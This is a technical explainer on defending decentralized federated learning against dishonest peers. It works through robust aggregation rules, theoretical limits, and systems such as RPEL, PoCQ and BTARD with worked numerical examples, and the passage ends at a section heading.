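Evaluators in this system earn more when their scores are close to the combined score, which can reward copying, as it does on Bittensor. Agreement is also a poor guide to quality. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.38 between evaluators' agreement and the quality of 2,000 outputs. The correlation was strongly negative for questions and weakly positive for summaries.

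The best evaluators in these experiments also compared outputs with reference answers, which a live network wouldn't have. In *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the same team trained evaluators that don't need reference answers. The most accurate one took about 15 milliseconds per output, and its scores had a correlation with quality of 0.83 for answers to questions but only 0.20 for summaries. Part of the gap may come from how quality was measured, because a good summary can use different words from the reference.

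### Applying these methods to peer rankings

Peers in TPFed need such evaluators less because they test their neighbours on reference data with known answers. But a peer's ranking score is still a mean of yes-or-no votes, equal to the share of its testers that put it in their top K. Using the median instead would turn the score into a majority vote.

Using the median instead of the mean would limit false ratings of peers that many others have tested. If ten honest peers leave D out of their top K and three accomplices include it, D's score falls from 0.23 under the mean to 0 under the median. But if only two honest peers have tested D, the three accomplices are the majority, and the median raises its score from 0.6 to 1. Newcomers would remain the easiest to promote falsely because few peers have tested them.

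Peer prediction would need simpler reports than full rankings. With grades from 1 to 5, a rater who sees a 1 knows that another rater is fairly likely to see a 2, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they see either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work. The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Their version of the formula handles such grades by also rewarding near matches, but the system must then know or estimate which grades tend to occur together. It would be easier to replace rankings with the question of whether a peer belongs in the top K.

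The payment must also outweigh whatever a rater gains from lying. Shnayder and colleagues assume that raters care only about the payment and the effort, not about what happens to the peers they rate. But C may care a great deal if pushing A down the rankings removes a rival, or if D's owner pays C to rate D highly.

Non-IID data is a more basic difficulty, because two honest hospitals may disagree about the same peer and both be right. Witt and colleagues assume that every task has one right answer, such as the digit in an image, and that differences in training data only make it harder to find. But whether A is a good partner has no single right answer, because it depends on whose patients the model is for.

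Suppose 30% of the hospitals are heart units and the rest are general hospitals. Half of the peers suit only heart units and the other half suit only general hospitals, and every hospital's tests are right 90% of the time. An honest heart unit agrees with a general hospital on only 18% of peers, so it earns 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.32, or about −0.13. It would earn +0.13 by reporting the opposite of its findings. The formula scores it exactly like a client that reverses its labels. Real hospitals would rarely disagree so completely, but the minority would still earn less for equally careful work.

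A majority vote has the same fault, since the general hospitals would give a score of zero to every peer that suits heart units. The system could handle rewards and ratings for heart units separately, but it would have to identify them first. If it grouped hospitals by similarity code, colluders could join any group by copying a member's code.

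## Robust aggregation: limiting the damage without identifying the liars

A peer can combine what it receives using a rule whose result a few false contributions cannot change much, so it doesn't have to work out who is lying. Tian and colleagues, for example, took the median of evaluators' scores. This approach is called robust aggregation when it is applied to model updates.

### Five updates, one of them false

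Suppose H and four neighbours have updates with only two parameters. H, A, F and G are honest, and D sends numbers meant to skew the others' models.

| Peer | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| F | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| G | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| D | −10 | 20 |

The average of the four honest updates is (1.1, 2.1). H wants to get close to it without knowing which update is false, and allows for one liar. It could use any of these rules:

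- The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are the rules that Tian and colleagues used for scores, applied to each parameter separately. The trimmed mean again drops the highest and lowest value.
- Krum keeps a single update, the one with the closest company. H adds up the squared distances from each update to the three nearest others and picks the lowest total. A wins with 0.90, while D's total is over 1,300.
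- MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, in this case four.
- Clipping limits how far each neighbour can pull H from its own update. H measures each neighbour's difference from itself, shortens any that exceed a limit, and adds a fifth of each to its own update. With the second-largest difference as the limit, D's difference shrinks from 20.9 to 0.85.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
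|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−1.12, 5.68) | 4.21 |
| Median | (1.00, 2.30) | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.93, 2.23) | 0.21 |
| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.14 |
| MultiKrum | (1.10, 2.10) | 0 |
| Clipping | (1.03, 2.28) | 0.20 |

If D sent (−1000, 2000) instead, the plain mean would move to about (−199, 402), and the other results would hardly change.

All these rules require H to set an upper limit on the number of liars. If D had an accomplice among the five and H still trimmed only one value from each end, a false value could stay in the average. If H sets the limit too high, it discards honest updates. Krum discards the most, since it keeps only one update out of five even when everyone is honest.

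### Why most of the updates must be honest

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the share of its inputs that an attacker must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) gives a breakdown point of roughly α for a trimmed mean that drops a share α of the values at each end. The median's breakdown point is about half, while one false value can move the plain mean arbitrarily far.

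No aggregation rule can limit the error when half or more of the peers lie. If five peers report 1 and five report 9, either group could be lying. The rule gives the same answer in both cases because its inputs are the same ten numbers. That answer must be wrong in at least one case, and the attacker can make the error as large as it wants by moving its reports further from the honest ones.

The error grows well before liars make up half of the participants. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule's worst-case error as the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They prove that with f liars among n participants, this error is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

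| Liars among 100 | Lowest possible coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 49 | 24.5 |

The rules in common use do worse than this minimum. With 10 liars among 100, the bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates. Engineers had long preferred MultiKrum because it worked better in tests, but nobody had proved it robust before these bounds.

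*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee based on the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. As long as most participants are honest, the output of the paper's best rule is at most 1.42 times the ball's radius from its centre. However, the rule has to examine every possible group of honest participants. With 3 liars among 10 participants there are 120 such groups, but with 30 among 100 there are about 3 × 10^25.

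### What changes without a server

Without a server that sends everyone the same result, a dishonest peer can tell each neighbour something different.

Suppose nine peers all exchange values with one another. Three honest peers hold 1, three other honest peers hold 9, and three liars send 1 to the first group and 9 to the second. Each peer in the first group has six 1s and three 9s, counting its own value. It must allow for three liars, so all three 9s could be false, and it can't safely move toward them. The second group is in the same position with the values reversed, so the two groups' values never get closer, even though two-thirds of the peers are honest.

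Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) show in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that this limit is general. In a fully connected network, no method can guarantee that honest peers move closer to their average unless fewer than a third of all peers are dishonest. Their method, CS+, uses the clipping rule from the example and has this guarantee when up to a fifth of peers are dishonest.

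Peers can remove part of this disadvantage by making liars send everyone the same update. For instance, if each peer had to post a digest of its update on a ledger, its neighbours could check that they had all received the same one. Some updates may still not reach everyone. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) have peers exchange and combine their results several times within each training round until they nearly agree. This adds messages, because every peer contacts every other peer in each exchange.

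Most large networks are not fully connected, so the pattern of links also matters. If the honest peers form two clusters joined by a few links, liars can keep the clusters apart by outweighing only those links. Gaucher and colleagues measure this weakness with the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when the honest peers are easy to split into two groups. They prove that no guarantee based on this number is possible once it falls to twice the maximum number of dishonest neighbours per peer. Algebraic connectivity equals the number of honest peers in a fully connected network. For ten honest peers in a ring, it is only 0.38, so even one dishonest neighbour per peer is too many.

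It also matters which peers are dishonest. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that tests with arbitrarily placed attackers can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### RPEL: drawing new neighbours every round

Peers can avoid depending on a fixed pattern of links by choosing new neighbours at random in each round. But a small random sample, like Tian and colleagues' samples of three evaluators, can have a dishonest majority even if most peers in the network are honest.

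Suppose three of ten peers are dishonest, and H draws four of the other nine. Six of the 126 possible draws include all three liars, which leaves H with three false updates against two honest ones, its own and one other. The chance of this is only 4.8%, but seven honest peers draw in every round, so the chance that at least one of them is outnumbered is 29% per round. Over 100 rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once.

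El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, studied how large the sample must be to prevent this. In their system, RPEL, each honest peer repeats these steps:

1. It trains briefly on its own data, averaging its recent training steps to reduce noise.
2. It draws s other peers at random and requests their models.
3. It combines these s models and its own by a robust rule that allows for up to b liars.

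The peer requests models and ignores any it didn't request. If peers sent out their models instead, attackers could send theirs to every honest peer in every round.

The limit b has to cover the worst draw any honest peer makes during the whole training run. In one experiment, 10 of 100 peers were dishonest and each peer sampled 15 others per round (s = 15). An honest peer met 1.5 liars per round on average, and the chance of meeting seven or more was about 1 in 25,000. But the 90 honest peers made 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, so El Mrini and colleagues set b at 7. Liars who made up 10% of the network could therefore supply 7 of the 16 models that a peer combined, or 44%. The chance that any honest peer would meet eight or more during the run, and so lose its honest majority, was just under 3%.

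The required sample size grows slowly with the size of the network. In a simulation of 100,000 peers, 10% of them dishonest, sampling 30 peers at a time was enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds.

| Peers | Models sent per round, all-to-all | Models sent per round, RPEL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | About 10 billion | About 3 million |

The theorem for RPEL concerns the squared gradient of the honest peers' average error, which is zero when no small change to the model would reduce that error. Averaged over T rounds, it is at most of the order of

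√((b + 1)σ² / ((s + 1)T)) + G² · (b + 1)/(s + 1)

where σ² is the noise from training on small random batches and G² measures how much the honest peers' data differ. More rounds shrink the first term, but the second one stays.

The theorem doesn't cover the paper's own experiments. Its proof requires an aggregation rule whose coefficient, as Bareilles and colleagues define it, is below 1/6. By their lower bound, this is possible only if fewer than an eighth of the models that a peer combines are false. With 7 false models among 16, as in the experiments, the coefficient is at least 3.5.

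The evidence that RPEL works with so many liars is therefore experimental. On handwritten digits, it reached very high accuracy against three kinds of attack, with 10 liars among 100 peers and with 6 among 30. On small photographs, with 3 liars among 20 peers, it reached almost 75% accuracy when each peer drew 6 others, about the same as when each contacted all 19. Methods with fixed neighbours and the same number of messages did worse, especially for the peer with the lowest accuracy. Each result comes from two or three runs, and the main photograph experiment divided the classes fairly evenly among the peers.

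RPEL also assumes that any peer can reach any other, that all peers work synchronously, and that dishonest peers answer on time. It is vulnerable to Sybil attacks too. An attacker who adds 900 accounts to a network of 100 honest peers will supply about 90% of the models those peers draw.

### What non-IID data make impossible

RPEL trains all peers to minimize the same quantity, the average error across honest peers. When honest peers' data differ, liars can be hard to tell apart from honest peers with unusual data.

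Suppose ten hospitals each send a one-parameter update. Seven general hospitals send 1, three heart units send 5, and up to three of the ten may be lying. If the heart units are lying, the honest average is 1. If three of the general hospitals are lying, the honest average is 19/7, or about 2.71. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be off by at least 0.86 in one of them. The median is 1, so using it ignores the heart units' updates even if nobody is lying.

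Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a theorem about training with a server. They describe the differences between honest participants with two numbers. G measures how far their gradients differ even where the average gradient is zero, and B how fast the differences can grow as the average gradient increases. Their results are:

- The share of liars must be below 1/(2 + B²). This is a half when B is 0, and a third when B is 1.
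- Below that share, the error that remains is at least proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), whatever the method.

With three liars among ten peers, raising B from 0 to 1 quadruples this minimum error. At B = 1, no method can tolerate a fourth liar.

Since some error is unavoidable, a fair test of a rule compares its error with the uncertainty in the data. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) considers every average that could be the honest one and finds the smallest ball containing them all. In the hospital example, the possible averages run from 1 to 2.71, so the ball's centre is 1.86 and its radius is 0.86. The centre is never more than one radius from the honest average.

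The paper compares this rule with two others. For n participants, at most t of whom lie, minimum-diameter averaging finds the n − t updates that are closest together and averages them. It can be off by two radii, as it would be here if it returned 1 and the true value were 2.71. The box algorithm first trims the extreme values of each parameter, which keeps every parameter within the range of the honest values. Its error can reach 2√n radii when the model has more than n parameters, as neural networks do.

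The rule with the best guarantee was the slowest in practice. Even without an attack, answering with the centre took 40,000 rounds to reach 77% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two passed 90% far sooner, on evenly divided data and with up to three of the ten clients reversing the signs of their updates. Both did much worse when each client had only two kinds of digit:

| Dishonest clients among ten | Box algorithm | Minimum-diameter averaging |
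|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 82% |
| 2 | 57% | Unstable |
| 3 | Did not converge | Did not converge |

In another test, where clients sent whole models instead of gradients, one attacker was enough to stop minimum-diameter averaging from converging, even on evenly divided data. The two methods can therefore fail with fewer liars than their guarantees allow, because a guarantee about one round's average doesn't ensure that training succeeds over many rounds.

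### Lies that look normal

An attacker can still distort the result under these rules by sending a plausible value. In the first example, the honest values of the first parameter run from 0.6 to 1.6 and average 1.1. The trimmed mean is 0.93 when D sends −10 and 0.97 when D sends 0.7, so a lie inside the honest range does four-fifths as much damage as the extreme one. D's 0.7 also looks less suspicious than F's honest value of 0.6.

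Attackers can also copy an honest peer's update, as the attackers in Roux and colleagues' study did with predictions. Suppose H, A, F and G are joined by three attackers who each send a copy of F's update. The median of the first parameter falls from 1.1 to 0.6, even though four of the seven peers are honest.

Robust aggregation limits how far attackers can push the result in one round, but they can push in the same direction every round. How much damage this does depends on why the honest updates differ. On IID data, they differ mainly because each peer trains on a random batch of examples. Averaging over several rounds cancels much of this noise, so a false update has to be closer to the honest ones to blend in. On non-IID data, the updates differ because the peers have different patients, and averaging over rounds doesn't remove those differences. Allouah and colleagues give this as the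 reason why noise reduction works well on IID data but helps little on non-IID data.

The attackers in the RPEL experiments could read the honest models before choosing their own, and one of their attacks was designed to stay within the spread of the honest models. RPEL withstood that attack, but a new one could still do better against the same rule.

### What similarity and ranking checks can add

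The impossibility results above assume that a peer can judge its neighbours only by their updates. In TPFed, H also has reference data with correct answers, which it can use to resolve cases that no robust rule can. If H is a heart unit, it can test whether a model trained by general hospitals or one trained by heart units predicts better for patients like its own. It can also reject eight bad neighbours out of ten, whereas a median would follow the majority. But the test can miss a lie that affects only types of patients absent from the reference data.

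Similarity codes could also help by reducing the differences that liars hide in. If the three heart units in the example combine only one another's updates, the honest spread falls from 4 to 0. But in a group of three, two liars would form a majority. Forged codes also make it easy for liars to join the group. If three general hospitals copied a heart unit's code, they would make up half of a group of six.

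Choosing partners by code therefore undermines the calculation behind RPEL, which holds only if attackers cannot influence who draws them. H could fill some of its places at random and the rest by code, test all its neighbours' predictions, and apply a robust rule to those that pass, though no published experiment appears to have tested this combination. TPFed, as published, tests neighbours but then averages their predictions. For the earlier risk estimates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.53 and the median is 0.7, so using the median would keep H fairly safe even if its check had missed the third neighbour.

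Peers can also combine rankings robustly, even without a ledger. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), peers turn their rankings into numbers and average them with their neighbours' until they agree. Converting the average back into a ranking limits the effect of numbers that no real ranking could produce. The method also becomes harder to manipulate as peers exchange more messages. It still needs enough honest votes, and each false but valid ranking counts as one vote.

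A robust aggregation rule limits the harm from neighbours that pass H's test when they should have failed. However, other peers cannot check H's test results unless H publishes its evidence, so without it they cannot tell an honest low ranking from bad-mouthing.

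## PoCQ: publishing the evidence behind every vote

PoCQ, short for Proof of Contribution Quality, requires peers to publish the measurements behind their votes so others can check them. Abed and colleagues released it in June 2026 and revised it that October. PoCQ's peers train one shared model, whereas each TPFed peer keeps its own. In every round, small committees of peers, called validators, vote on which updates go into the shared model. The peer that sent an update is called its worker.

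### Votes that only their author can check

PoCQ is meant to improve on two older systems, VBFL and LBFL. Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) introduced VBFL in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*. In each round of VBFL, every device takes one of three roles. Workers train, validators vote on the workers' updates, and miners collect the votes into a block for the ledger.

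Chen and colleagues first had each validator test a worker's model on the validator's own data and reject the model if it was much less accurate than the last shared one. This failed because honest models also lost accuracy sharply after a few passes over one device's data. In the final design, the validator trains the shared model for one pass on its own data and compares the worker's model with the result. If the worker's model is less accurate by more than 8 percentage points, the validator votes against it. An update counts if it gets at least as many votes for as against, and devices blacklist a worker that loses the vote six rounds in a row.

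In a test on handwritten digits, VBFL ran on 20 devices, three of which added random noise to their models. Accuracy was 87%, more than seven times that of ordinary federated learning under the same attack, but about ten points lower than with no attackers. When the three devices also reversed every vote they cast as validators, accuracy hardly changed. This was a mild test of false voting, because with five validators picked at random from the 20 devices, the three attackers would outvote the other two validators in fewer than 1% of rounds.

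The data were also IID, so one device's data were a fair test of another's model. Chen and colleagues chose the 8-point threshold using logs that recorded which devices were malicious, information that validators in a live network wouldn't have.

VBFL's ledger records how each validator voted, but the vote depends on the validator's private data, so nobody else can repeat the test. If C votes against A's update, C can always claim that A's model did badly on C's patients.

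VBFL also rewards peer E for lying about its work. A worker whose update passes validation earns a reward equal to its number of records times its number of training passes, and the worker reports both numbers. If E claimed 20,000 records and five passes, it would earn 100,000 units, four times as much as a peer that really trained five times on 5,000 records. These rewards matter because the miner with the most accumulated rewards decides which block the others accept.

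LBFL is a lighter system in which a selected committee votes and a single miner writes the block. Its validators also train for one pass to judge an update. Abed and colleagues object that LBFL relies on a majority vote and has no specific defence against validators that vote falsely.

### How an update gets its votes

A round of PoCQ goes as follows:

1. Each peer trains the shared model on its own data. It then posts a commitment to its update, along with the norm of each layer of the update.
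2. The hash of the previous block determines which validators judge which update. Any peer can repeat this calculation.
3. Each worker sends its update to its committee, and each validator compares the update with the median of those it already holds.
4. The validators publish their votes together with the values they measured.
5. A worker whose update was rejected may challenge the decision. The accepted updates go into the shared model.

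The norm of a list of numbers is its length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If part of an update were (3, 4), that part's norm would be 5.

A validator checks both the size and the direction of an update. For size, it divides each layer's norm by the median norm for that layer. The ratio should be between 0.1 and 2.5. The upper limit catches updates enlarged by noise, and the lower limit catches updates too small to reflect real training.

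The validator checks an update's direction by computing the cosine of the angle between it and the median update. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. PoCQ accepts values down to −0.1, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. The limit is loose because honest peers with unusual data can produce updates that have little in common with the median.

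Validators need no test data and no extra training for these checks, which makes them faster than those in VBFL and LBFL.

In an earlier version of PoCQ, the validator checked only the size of an update. It compared the norm of the whole update with the norm of its own update and rejected the worker's update if the ratio was too high. An update of all zeros would have passed, and so would one with its direction reversed. Workers also formed their own committees from peers that offered to serve, so a dishonest worker could have chosen its accomplices. The revised version addresses all these problems.

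### One vote, step by step

Suppose the shared model has four layers, and F is a validator on A's committee. F calculates these ratios:

| Layer | Norm in A's update | Median norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

All four are within the limits. F also finds a cosine of 0.35, well above −0.1, so it votes "valid" and publishes the values.

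If D had sent the same update with every sign reversed, the ratios would be identical but the cosine would be −0.35, and F would vote "invalid". If D had instead added random noise with a variance of 1 to every parameter, the update would easily fail the size check. In a layer of 10,000 parameters, such noise has a norm of about 100, which in layer 2 would give a ratio of about 40.

D could do better by sending only random numbers, scaled to the usual norm for each layer, using norms from the previous round's ledger entries. A long list of random numbers is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so its cosine would be close to 0. With the limits above, D would pass both checks without having trained.

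### What the ledger can and cannot prove

Now suppose C is also on A's committee and wants A's update rejected. In another round, C sits on the committee for D, its accomplice, and wants D's reversed update accepted. C could lie in several ways:

| C's lie | What contradicts it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes "invalid" on A but publishes the true values | The published values | Any peer |
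| Reports a ratio of 4 for A's second layer | The norms on the ledger, which give 1.2 | Any peer |
| Reports a cosine of −0.4 for A | The updates themselves, which give 0.35 | Only A, if its update is rejected |
| Reports a cosine of 0.35 for D | The updates themselves, which give −0.35 | Nobody |

Any peer can recompute the ratios because A's norms are on the ledger. The committee assignments are public too, so everyone knows which updates C held and can work out the median norms. C has signed its vote, so a mismatch proves that C broke the rules.

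The cosine depends on every parameter of the updates, and the ledger doesn't store the parameters. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, storing the updates of 20 peers would add 8 gigabytes to the ledger over 100 rounds. Four norms take only 16 bytes per update.

Checking a cosine therefore requires going back to the updates. Under PoCQ's rules, only the rejected worker can start a challenge. This keeps outsiders from flooding the network with challenges, but it also means nobody can contest a vote that wrongly accepts an update. The honest validators on D's committee have D's update and can see that it points the wrong way, but they can only vote against it.

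False cosines do the most damage when colluders outnumber the honest validators on a committee. The table gives the chance of this for committees of five picked at random from the other 19 peers, assuming all votes count equally.

| Colluders among 20 peers | Majority on an honest worker's committee | Majority on a fellow colluder's committee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 44% | 34% |

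A colluder that writes a block might be able to improve these odds, because the block's hash determines the next committees. In the earlier version, each block contained a timestamp. If the colluder can vary the timestamp slightly, it gets a different hash each time and can keep the one that gives it the most favorable committees. Four colluders who want a majority on one member's committee would need about 100 attempts, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. A source of randomness that no peer can influence, such as the Drand values that Bittensor uses, would prevent this.

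The earlier version also took reputation from validators on the losing side of a vote. This discourages false votes as long as honest validators usually win, but when colluders win, the honest validators lose reputation.

### The simulated bad-mouthers

Abed and colleagues tested bad-mouthing in a network of 20 peers with non-IID data, where accuracy without any attack was 77.59%.

| Bad-mouthing validators | Removed | Honest peers removed | Accuracy |
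|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |

PoCQ removed all of them, even when they made up nine of the 20 peers (45%). Accuracy was slightly lower in that case, perhaps because only the other 11 peers' data was left for training.

Abed and colleagues say that the number of bad-mouthers makes no difference, because each one's signed vote proves the violation. This is true of the bad-mouthers they simulated, which voted "invalid" whatever they measured, so their votes contradicted values that any peer could recompute. But none of them falsified a cosine to justify its vote, and the paper reports no test of the challenge procedure.

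A more careful bad-mouther would publish the correct ratios and a false cosine of, say, −0.4, and nothing on the ledger would contradict its vote. With nine such validators, about 44% of honest updates would face a majority of bad-mouthers, and the outcome would depend on whether the rejected workers could prove their case. The experiment shows that PoCQ catches false votes that contradict the ledger, but not how well the network would cope with false cosines.

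### Expulsion and suspension

PoCQ's penalties depend on the type of evidence. It permanently excludes a peer that provably breaks a rule, for example by publishing a vote that contradicts the ledger. If the evidence is only statistical, such as a run of unusual updates, PoCQ suspends the peer temporarily.

The earlier version permanently blacklisted any peer whose reputation fell too low. Abed and colleagues tested it on three image datasets, each divided among the peers in three ways, from evenly to very unevenly. Each of the nine experiments had 16 honest peers and four attackers that added random noise.

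| System | Attackers blacklisted, of 36 | Honest peers blacklisted, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ, earlier version | 36 | 9 |
| VBFL | 36 | 43 |
| LBFL | 28 | 62 |

PoCQ did much better than the others, but it still permanently excluded nine honest peers. Abed and colleagues give the example of a hospital with rare patients, which can send honest updates that look like an attack. Excluding it would remove the data that the other hospitals are least able to replace. Temporary suspension reduces the harm from this mistake, but it also gives attackers another chance.

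Every attacker in these experiments used noise with a variance of 1, which a size check detects easily. The results therefore provide little evidence about attackers that adapt to the check.

### Poisoned updates

The revised version was tested against five poisoning attacks, including some designed to avoid detection. These tests used only PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. Again, four of the 20 peers were attackers.

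PoCQ had the best overall accuracy of the three blockchain systems and rejected far fewer honest updates. On non-IID data, its precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 0.581, compared with 0.391 and 0.181 for the two older systems. About 42% of PoCQ's rejections were therefore still of honest updates. A fifth of the peers were attackers, so rejecting updates at random would give a precision of about 0.2, and the weakest system did no better than that. PoCQ also excluded few honest peers from the network.

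PoCQ detected none of the updates in the "A Little Is Enough" (LIE) attack, in which attackers keep their updates within the spread of honest updates. Abed and colleagues argue that with four attackers among 20 peers, stricter limits would make the model worse, because rejecting more honest updates would do more harm than such attacks do. They add that the difference between the two harms shrinks as the share of attackers grows.

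The comparison also included robust aggregation rules such as the median, Krum and the trimmed mean. These rules had access to every peer's update, whereas a PoCQ validator sees only a few. Abed and colleagues claim the best overall accuracy only among the blockchain systems, so the tests don't show that committees and votes produce a better model than a good aggregation rule. But an aggregation rule alone leaves no record that other peers could use to expel a dishonest validator.

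### When half of the peers are attackers

PoCQ failed when 10 of the 20 peers reversed the signs of their updates. The attackers' updates all pointed in the same wrong direction. When a validator held more of the attackers' updates than honest ones, the median also pointed in that direction, which made the honest updates look anomalous. PoCQ soon excluded most of the honest peers.

Larger committees didn't help, because they drew on the same population and so contained the same share of attackers. The other systems and aggregation rules also failed once attackers made up half the network. Abed and colleagues point out that a trusted set of examples could get around this limit, but the peers would then depend on whoever supplied it, as they would on a central server. In TPFed, H can use its own reference data because it decides only what goes into its own model, whereas PoCQ's peers have to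 agree on what goes into a shared one.

Attackers can also approach this limit when PoCQ excludes other peers. In another experiment, six bad-mouthers joined four peers that used the Fang attack, which also keeps poisoned updates within the normal range. PoCQ removed the six bad-mouthers but none of the four poisoners, and it suspended four honest peers. That left ten active peers, so the poisoners' share of the network doubled from 20% to 40%. Accuracy fell to 67.72%, almost ten points below the level without an attack.

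Doubling the poisoners' share of the network more than doubles their effect on the median. If a validator holds five randomly chosen updates, the chance that at least three are poisoned rises from 3% with four poisoners among 20 peers to 26% with four among ten. Expelling the bad-mouthers was still reasonable, because their votes were false. But when each expulsion makes the remaining attackers more powerful, suspending honest peers by mistake does more harm. The network could suspend fewer peers on statistical evidence when its membership has shrunk.

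A network of 20 peers is also too small to show how the system would behave at scale. If 20% of 1,000 peers were poisoners and each validator held five updates, poisoned updates would be in the majority for about 6% of validators, or roughly 60 in every round. Each committee has several validators, so most of these errors would be outvoted, but some committees would probably reach the wrong decision. Larger reference sets would reduce the risk but require more communication.

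Testing on a single dataset matters most for the limits on the size and direction of updates. How much honest updates differ depends on the model, the data and the stage of training, so limits that suit small tissue images may be too strict or too loose for hospital records. The earlier version was tested on three datasets, but it used a different check, so those tests don't show whether these limits suit other data.

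### Why signatures take longer than validation

Validation in PoCQ took an average of 125 milliseconds per validator in each round, compared with 253 milliseconds in the faster of the two older systems and 1,530 in the slower one. PoCQ's complete protocol, including signatures and the ledger, made a training round about 8% longer.

Signatures took up more of the protocol's time than validation did, probably because a validator tests only a few updates, while every peer has to check messages from the whole network. With 20 peers and committees of five, each validator tests an average of five updates per round. But the peers produce 20 signed commitments and 100 signed votes, and a peer must check all 120 signatures to verify the record.

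With 1,000 peers and committees of the same size, a validator would still test about five updates, but checking the full record would mean verifying 6,000 signatures. Peers could instead check a random sample or use a signature scheme that verifies many signatures at once. A much larger model would make validation slower, because the validator has to process every parameter, but the number of signatures would stay the same.

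The 8% also depends on how long peers train between votes. If they trained twice as long in each round, the same checks would add only about 4%.

### Copied updates

Abed and colleagues also tested four free-riders that did no training. Some re-sent an update from an earlier round, which the paper calls a replay, and others copied a neighbour's current update.

| What the free-riders sent | Removed, of 4 | Accuracy |
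|---|---|---|
| An exact replay | 4 | 77.15% |
| An exact copy | 4 | 77.65% |
| A slightly altered replay | 2 | 74.93% |
| A slightly altered copy | 0 | 77.20% |

The ledger exposed the exact replays and copies because it already held their commitments, but it did not expose the altered ones. PoCQ caught none of the altered copies, though two of the peers with altered replays eventually lost enough reputation to be removed, partly because some of their updates were too small to pass as real training.

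Accuracy with the altered copies was only 0.4 points lower than without an attack. Abed and colleagues explain that an altered copy stays close to the honest update it came from, so it does little harm to the model. But the copier still receives the shared model and builds a reputation without doing any work.

Copies can also distort the model if they all come from one peer. Suppose 16 honest peers, including F, each send an update, and four free-riders copy F's. If all updates have equal weight, F's update makes up 25% of the average instead of about 6%. This could skew the model toward heart patients if F were a heart unit and most of the others were general hospitals.

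In principle, the commitments should make copying harder, because a free-rider would have to get the update early, for instance from an accomplice. But an attacker with five accounts can train once, make four slightly different copies and commit to all five on time. Each account then gains reputation and a place on committees.

Stricter limits on size and direction wouldn't solve this, since the copies are as normal as the original. Rejecting updates that are too similar would also be risky, because honest peers with similar data may send similar updates. Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ would have to tie each update to the work that produced it. For example, other peers could repeat part of the training and compare the results.

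## BTARD, Gauntlet and Covenant-72B: rechecking a sample of peers' work

Repeating a peer's training exposes even a slightly altered copy, but if each of 16 peers repeated everyone else's work, the network would do 16 times as much computing. Rechecking a small random sample takes far less computing and still deters cheating if peers can't predict when they will be checked.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol built on this idea. Its creators first released it in 2021 for volunteers who pool their computers to train one large model on public data. Gauntlet, a later system that runs on Bittensor, also samples peers' updates, but it measures how much each one improves the model instead of repeating the work behind it. Peers have used Gauntlet to train two language models, the larger of which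 is Covenant-72B.

### One step of BTARD

Peers in BTARD exchange gradients. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. Each peer computes its gradient on a small batch of examples determined by a public random seed, so any peer can work out which examples another peer should have used.

1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are peers, and broadcasts a hash of every part.
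2. The peers swap parts, so that the first peer collects everyone's first part, the second peer everyone's second part, and so on.
3. Each peer combines the parts it has collected, using a clipping rule that limits the pull of extreme values. It broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number, which picks m validators and one peer for each of them to check.
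5. Each validator recomputes that peer's gradient and compares it with the hashes from the first step. It does this instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step of training.

An attacker therefore has to commit to a false gradient before it knows whether anyone will check it.

The joint draw uses commit-reveal. Each peer first commits to a random string. After all peers have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them so that the result is random as long as at least one string is. If a peer refuses to reveal its string, the others ban it and draw again.

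### What happens to a false accuser

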